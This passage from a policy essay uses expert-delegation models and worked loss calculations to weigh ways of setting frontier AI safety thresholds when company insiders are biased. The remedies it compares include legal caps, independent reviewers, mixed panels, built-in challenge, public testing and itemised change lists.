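The regulator cannot solve this problem by correcting for the bias. Suppose everyone knows that an expert wants a limit 0.2 higher than it should be. If the regulator subtracts 0.2 from the expert's recommendation, the expert will add 0.4. If the regulator subtracts 0.4, the expert will add 0.6, and soon the regulator can learn nothing from the exact figure. A vague statement such as "the limit should be very low" can still be credible, because the expert's only alternative is to say that it should be much higher, and that might produce a limit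 too high even for the expert.

A supervisor who scaled up banks' risk estimates to match actual defaults would face the same difficulty, because banks that expected the correction could lower their estimates further.

### Four ways to use the same expert

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives formulas for the standard example, which can represent a safety threshold. The right threshold lies somewhere between 0, the strictest, and 1, the laxest, and every position is equally likely. Only the expert knows where it is, and the expert wants the chosen threshold to be higher than the right one by *b*, here 0.2. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the right one, so an error of 0.4 is four times as bad as an error of 0.2.

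The regulator can use the expert in four ways:

- Ignore the expert. The regulator's best choice is then the middle, 0.5. The average squared distance from the middle of a range of width *w* is *w*²/12, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.
- Ask for advice. The expert can credibly report only whether the right threshold is below or above 0.1, and the regulator picks the middle of that range, 0.05 or 0.55. The dividing line is at 0.1 because an expert who knows that 0.1 is right wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.05 and 0.55, and so has no reason to prefer either answer. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1²/12 + 0.9 × 0.9²/12, or 0.061.
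- Let the expert decide. The threshold is then always 0.2 too high, and the loss is 0.2², or 0.040.
- Let the expert decide, but forbid anything above 0.8. When the right threshold is below 0.6, the expert still sets it 0.2 too high. When it is between 0.6 and 1, the expert chooses 0.8, which is the middle of that range. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.4²/12, or 0.029.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker can do better by handing a decision to a biased expert than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. The only drawback of handing over the decision is the expert's bias, because an expert who decides uses everything they know, while one who only advises holds most of it back.

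The formulas show where that limit lies in the example:

| Bias (*b*) | No expert | Advice | Expert decides | Expert decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Letting the expert decide freely produces a loss of *b*², which exceeds the 1/12 loss from having no expert once *b* is above about 0.29. Advice stops being useful a little earlier, at *b* = 0.25. With the best cap, 1 − *b*, the expert is worth using until *b* reaches 0.5.

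An expert can therefore be clearly biased and still deserve a large say, if the decision would otherwise be made in ignorance. Even the chemical limits that NIOSH singled out as too lax were typically only 2.5 times its own. An official with no knowledge of toxicology could easily have been wrong by much more than that, since the chemical committee's limits for two substances, chlorine dioxide and acetaldehyde, differed from each other a thousandfold. The committee was worth listening to except where the government already had a better estimate.

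People also gave more informative advice than the theory's simplest equilibrium predicted in a laboratory experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), especially when a conflict of interest was likely. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four possible situations they were in. Both preferred the same project in three of the situations, and their interests were opposed in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted.

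The participants had far less at stake than an AI company does, but the result suggests that officials should trust insiders more on questions where the company and the public want the same answer. For instance, a company loses money if a rival steals its model, so its staff have little reason to exaggerate how well they can prevent that. They have more reason to exaggerate how well they can stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

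### Where AI departs from the example

In the example, the regulator knows the size of the bias. Nobody knows it for AI companies, and a mistake can be serious. Suppose the regulator assumes a bias of 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but the bias is really 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.088, slightly worse than having no expert. If the regulator instead assumes a bias of 0.4 and sets the cap at 0.6, but the bias is really 0.2, the expected loss is 0.040, about half the loss without an expert.

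He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, also found it safest to assume the largest plausible bias when a decision-maker knows only an upper limit on the bias, has no idea which circumstances are likely, and wants to keep the worst possible loss small. But the best rule in this case varies the expert's limits at random, which would be hard to defend in a safety law, and with a bias of 0.2 it reduces the worst loss only from 0.040 to 0.039. No fixed limit can reduce the worst loss at all. A simple cap can therefore help only by reducing the average loss, and this benefit depends on having some idea of which thresholds are likely to be right.

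The bias is also unlikely to stay constant. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies similar rules, calls constant bias the more economically restrictive of its two main assumptions. German banks underestimated risk most where a low estimate saved them the most capital. Jain and Roy describe a company whose regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. A good sales forecast then makes the manager's account of local conditions less credible, even though the two are unrelated. By the same reasoning, AI staff's judgement of a model is least credible just before a profitable release. Regulators would get better advice if they settled the threshold and the tests long before then.

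#### Errors that cannot be undone

The example treats a threshold that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. But a company can release a model later if the threshold was too strict, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic that a lax threshold could allow.

Suppose that an error on the lax side does ten times as much harm as an equal error on the strict side. Without an expert, the regulator should then choose about 0.24 instead of 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.19. An expert with a bias of 0.2 who decides freely causes a loss of 10 × 0.2², or 0.40, about twice as much. Letting the expert decide freely is now worse than having no expert once the bias exceeds 0.14, instead of 0.29. The best cap on the expert's choice falls from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the loss with that cap is 0.18, only slightly less than the 0.19 without an expert.

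The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and too much caution also does harm, such as delaying medical research. But the calculation shows how quickly the case for deferring to insiders weakens when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, and favors erring on the side of safety when data are scarce.

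#### Mistakes that experts share

The expert in the example knows exactly where the threshold should be, but no one yet knows where to set thresholds for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues point to a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technological change.

Suppose the expert's own estimate is typically wrong by 0.2, in either direction. The expected loss from letting the expert decide is the square of the bias plus the square of the typical error. That comes to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, almost as much as the expected loss with no expert.

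Consulting more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. The average of four experts whose errors are unrelated is typically wrong by half as much, so the loss falls to 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05. If all four make the same mistake, the loss stays at 0.08. AI companies hire from the same small field and use similar tests, so agreement between them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's on self-replication, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

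### Judging the remedies

#### Fixed limits on discretion

The theory supports a legal cap more strongly than any other remedy. In Jain and Roy's main example, by committing to a cap in advance, the decision-maker reduced the expected loss by 72 percent compared with relying on advice. The output floor in bank regulation works similarly.

An AI law could set a maximum for each capability threshold and let developers choose anything stricter. For example, it could require stronger safeguards for any model that helps more than a given share of novices complete a simulated attack. Unlike the output floor, this cap would not need an agreed formula for the total risk. But it would overrule some insiders who are right to want a laxer threshold. In the example with a cap of 0.8, this happens a fifth of the time, and in those cases the threshold is too strict by 0.1 on average. Legislators would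 also need enough independent knowledge to choose the cap and to revise it as tests improve.

All three bills in Congress include the power to block a model, but Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who needs approval has a reason to propose whatever will be approved, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. However, a veto can also stop the worst proposals, which matters more when the harm is irreversible. Officials with their own evaluators inside the company would also lose less by keeping a veto, because they would not have to learn everything from the proposal.

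Another reason to make AI companies argue their case to a regulator is that they may then run tests they would otherwise have skipped. Most of the theory assumes that the expert already has the information, but AI companies decide which tests to run. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what matters to them, but one who has to persuade someone else can have a reason to gather evidence that is equally useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation.

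#### Reviewers without financial ties

FDA advisers' votes and studies of people who moved between jobs suggest that excluding people with an interest in one company would remove some bias, though it might have changed few results at the FDA. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers already exclude most direct financial interests.

But choosing independent evaluators can mean losing expertise. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. Reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise at least matched the harm from their bias, so Li warned that seeking impartial reviewers might make decisions worse. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an account of the research,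 raises the same question about who should help regulate Wall Street.

Li's result may not apply to AI thresholds. The reviewers mostly favoured their own field, whereas an AI company's employee may have much of their wealth in its shares. Also, a bad grant wastes only a limited amount of money.

In the standard example, an unbiased outsider whose estimates are typically off by 0.2 does as well as an insider who knows the truth but has a bias of 0.2. Both produce a loss of 0.04. If the outsider is typically off by only 0.1, the loss falls to 0.01. Whether reviewers should be independent therefore depends largely on how much access and training they get.

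#### Mixed panels

A panel of insiders and outsiders can in principle do better than either group. If the insider and the outsider who is typically wrong by 0.2 each name a threshold, taking the midpoint halves both the insider's bias and the outsider's error. The loss is then 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, which is half the loss from relying on either one alone.

But the insider may anticipate the averaging and ask for a threshold 0.4 too high. That moves the midpoint back up to 0.2 too high on average and raises the loss to 0.05, which is worse than relying on either person alone. A larger panel can reduce this problem by taking the median answer instead of the average, because raising an answer that is already above the median doesn't change the result.

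Which outsiders sit on the panel also matters. Kwak suggests drawing regulators from more varied backgrounds, because people who have spent their careers around one industry tend to trust it. Varied backgrounds would also make it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. A company's engineer, a former employee and a researcher the company funds might have three different employers and still overlook the same things.

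#### Built-in challenge

Kwak also proposes ways to ensure that someone argues against the industry's view. An agency could employ "devil's advocates", or the government could appoint a public advocate to speak for consumers. Under an arrangement called tripartism, an independent group would get full access to the regulatory process and the right to enforce the rules if the regulator did not.

An experiment that Kwak cites gives this some support. People playing opposing sides in a lawsuit usually judge their own case too favourably. When the experimenters made them list its weaknesses, this bias disappeared and they reached settlements more easily. Before deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, an AI company could ask staff to write the strongest argument that it has, and publish that argument with the decision.

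An opponent's bias can also be useful. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official passes on only part of the information, which weakens the junior's incentive to exaggerate. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better this way than by letting the junior decide. An evaluator who is too worried about AI might therefore be a good person to relay the claims of a company that is not worried enough.

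Built-in challenge loses little expertise, because the insiders stay involved. However, officials can hear the challenge and ignore it, as the Fed ignored Rajan's warning in 2005. Kwak accepts that close relationships with an industry help regulators get information, so a permanently hostile critic might make company staff less willing to talk. But he thinks cultural capture may be harder to prevent than bribery, because people who have absorbed an industry's outlook do not know where their opinions came from.

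#### Public funding of independent testing

Public funding would reduce insiders' advantage by giving outsiders the staff and equipment to make their own estimates, while the other remedies mostly limit what insiders can do with that advantage.

Among the earlier cases, Basel III is the best evidence that independent estimates help, because officials had their own estimate of the economic cost and did not have to rely on the banks' figure. But OSHA had NIOSH's stricter figures for many chemicals and still adopted laxer ones, so independent estimates help only if the people who set the threshold have to take them seriously. A law could require them to explain publicly why they chose a laxer figure.

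Public testing would mostly require money and staff, since skilled AI testers can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Public testers would also need access to the models and to the companies' private results. A laboratory that could test only public versions might do no better than the outsider who is typically wrong by 0.2.

#### Itemised lists of changes

Requiring companies to list every change to a framework, its direction, and the reason for it would lose almost no expertise, because insiders would still make the decisions. Zhu's work suggests that a marked-up copy does this better than a written summary.

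A list of threshold changes cannot stop companies from loosening thresholds, but it would make it easier to check whether they do so mostly when a model is about to cross one. The list should also cover changes to the tests, such as how long testers have, which tools they may use and what score counts as a pass, because a company can make a threshold harder to reach by changing any of these without editing its framework.
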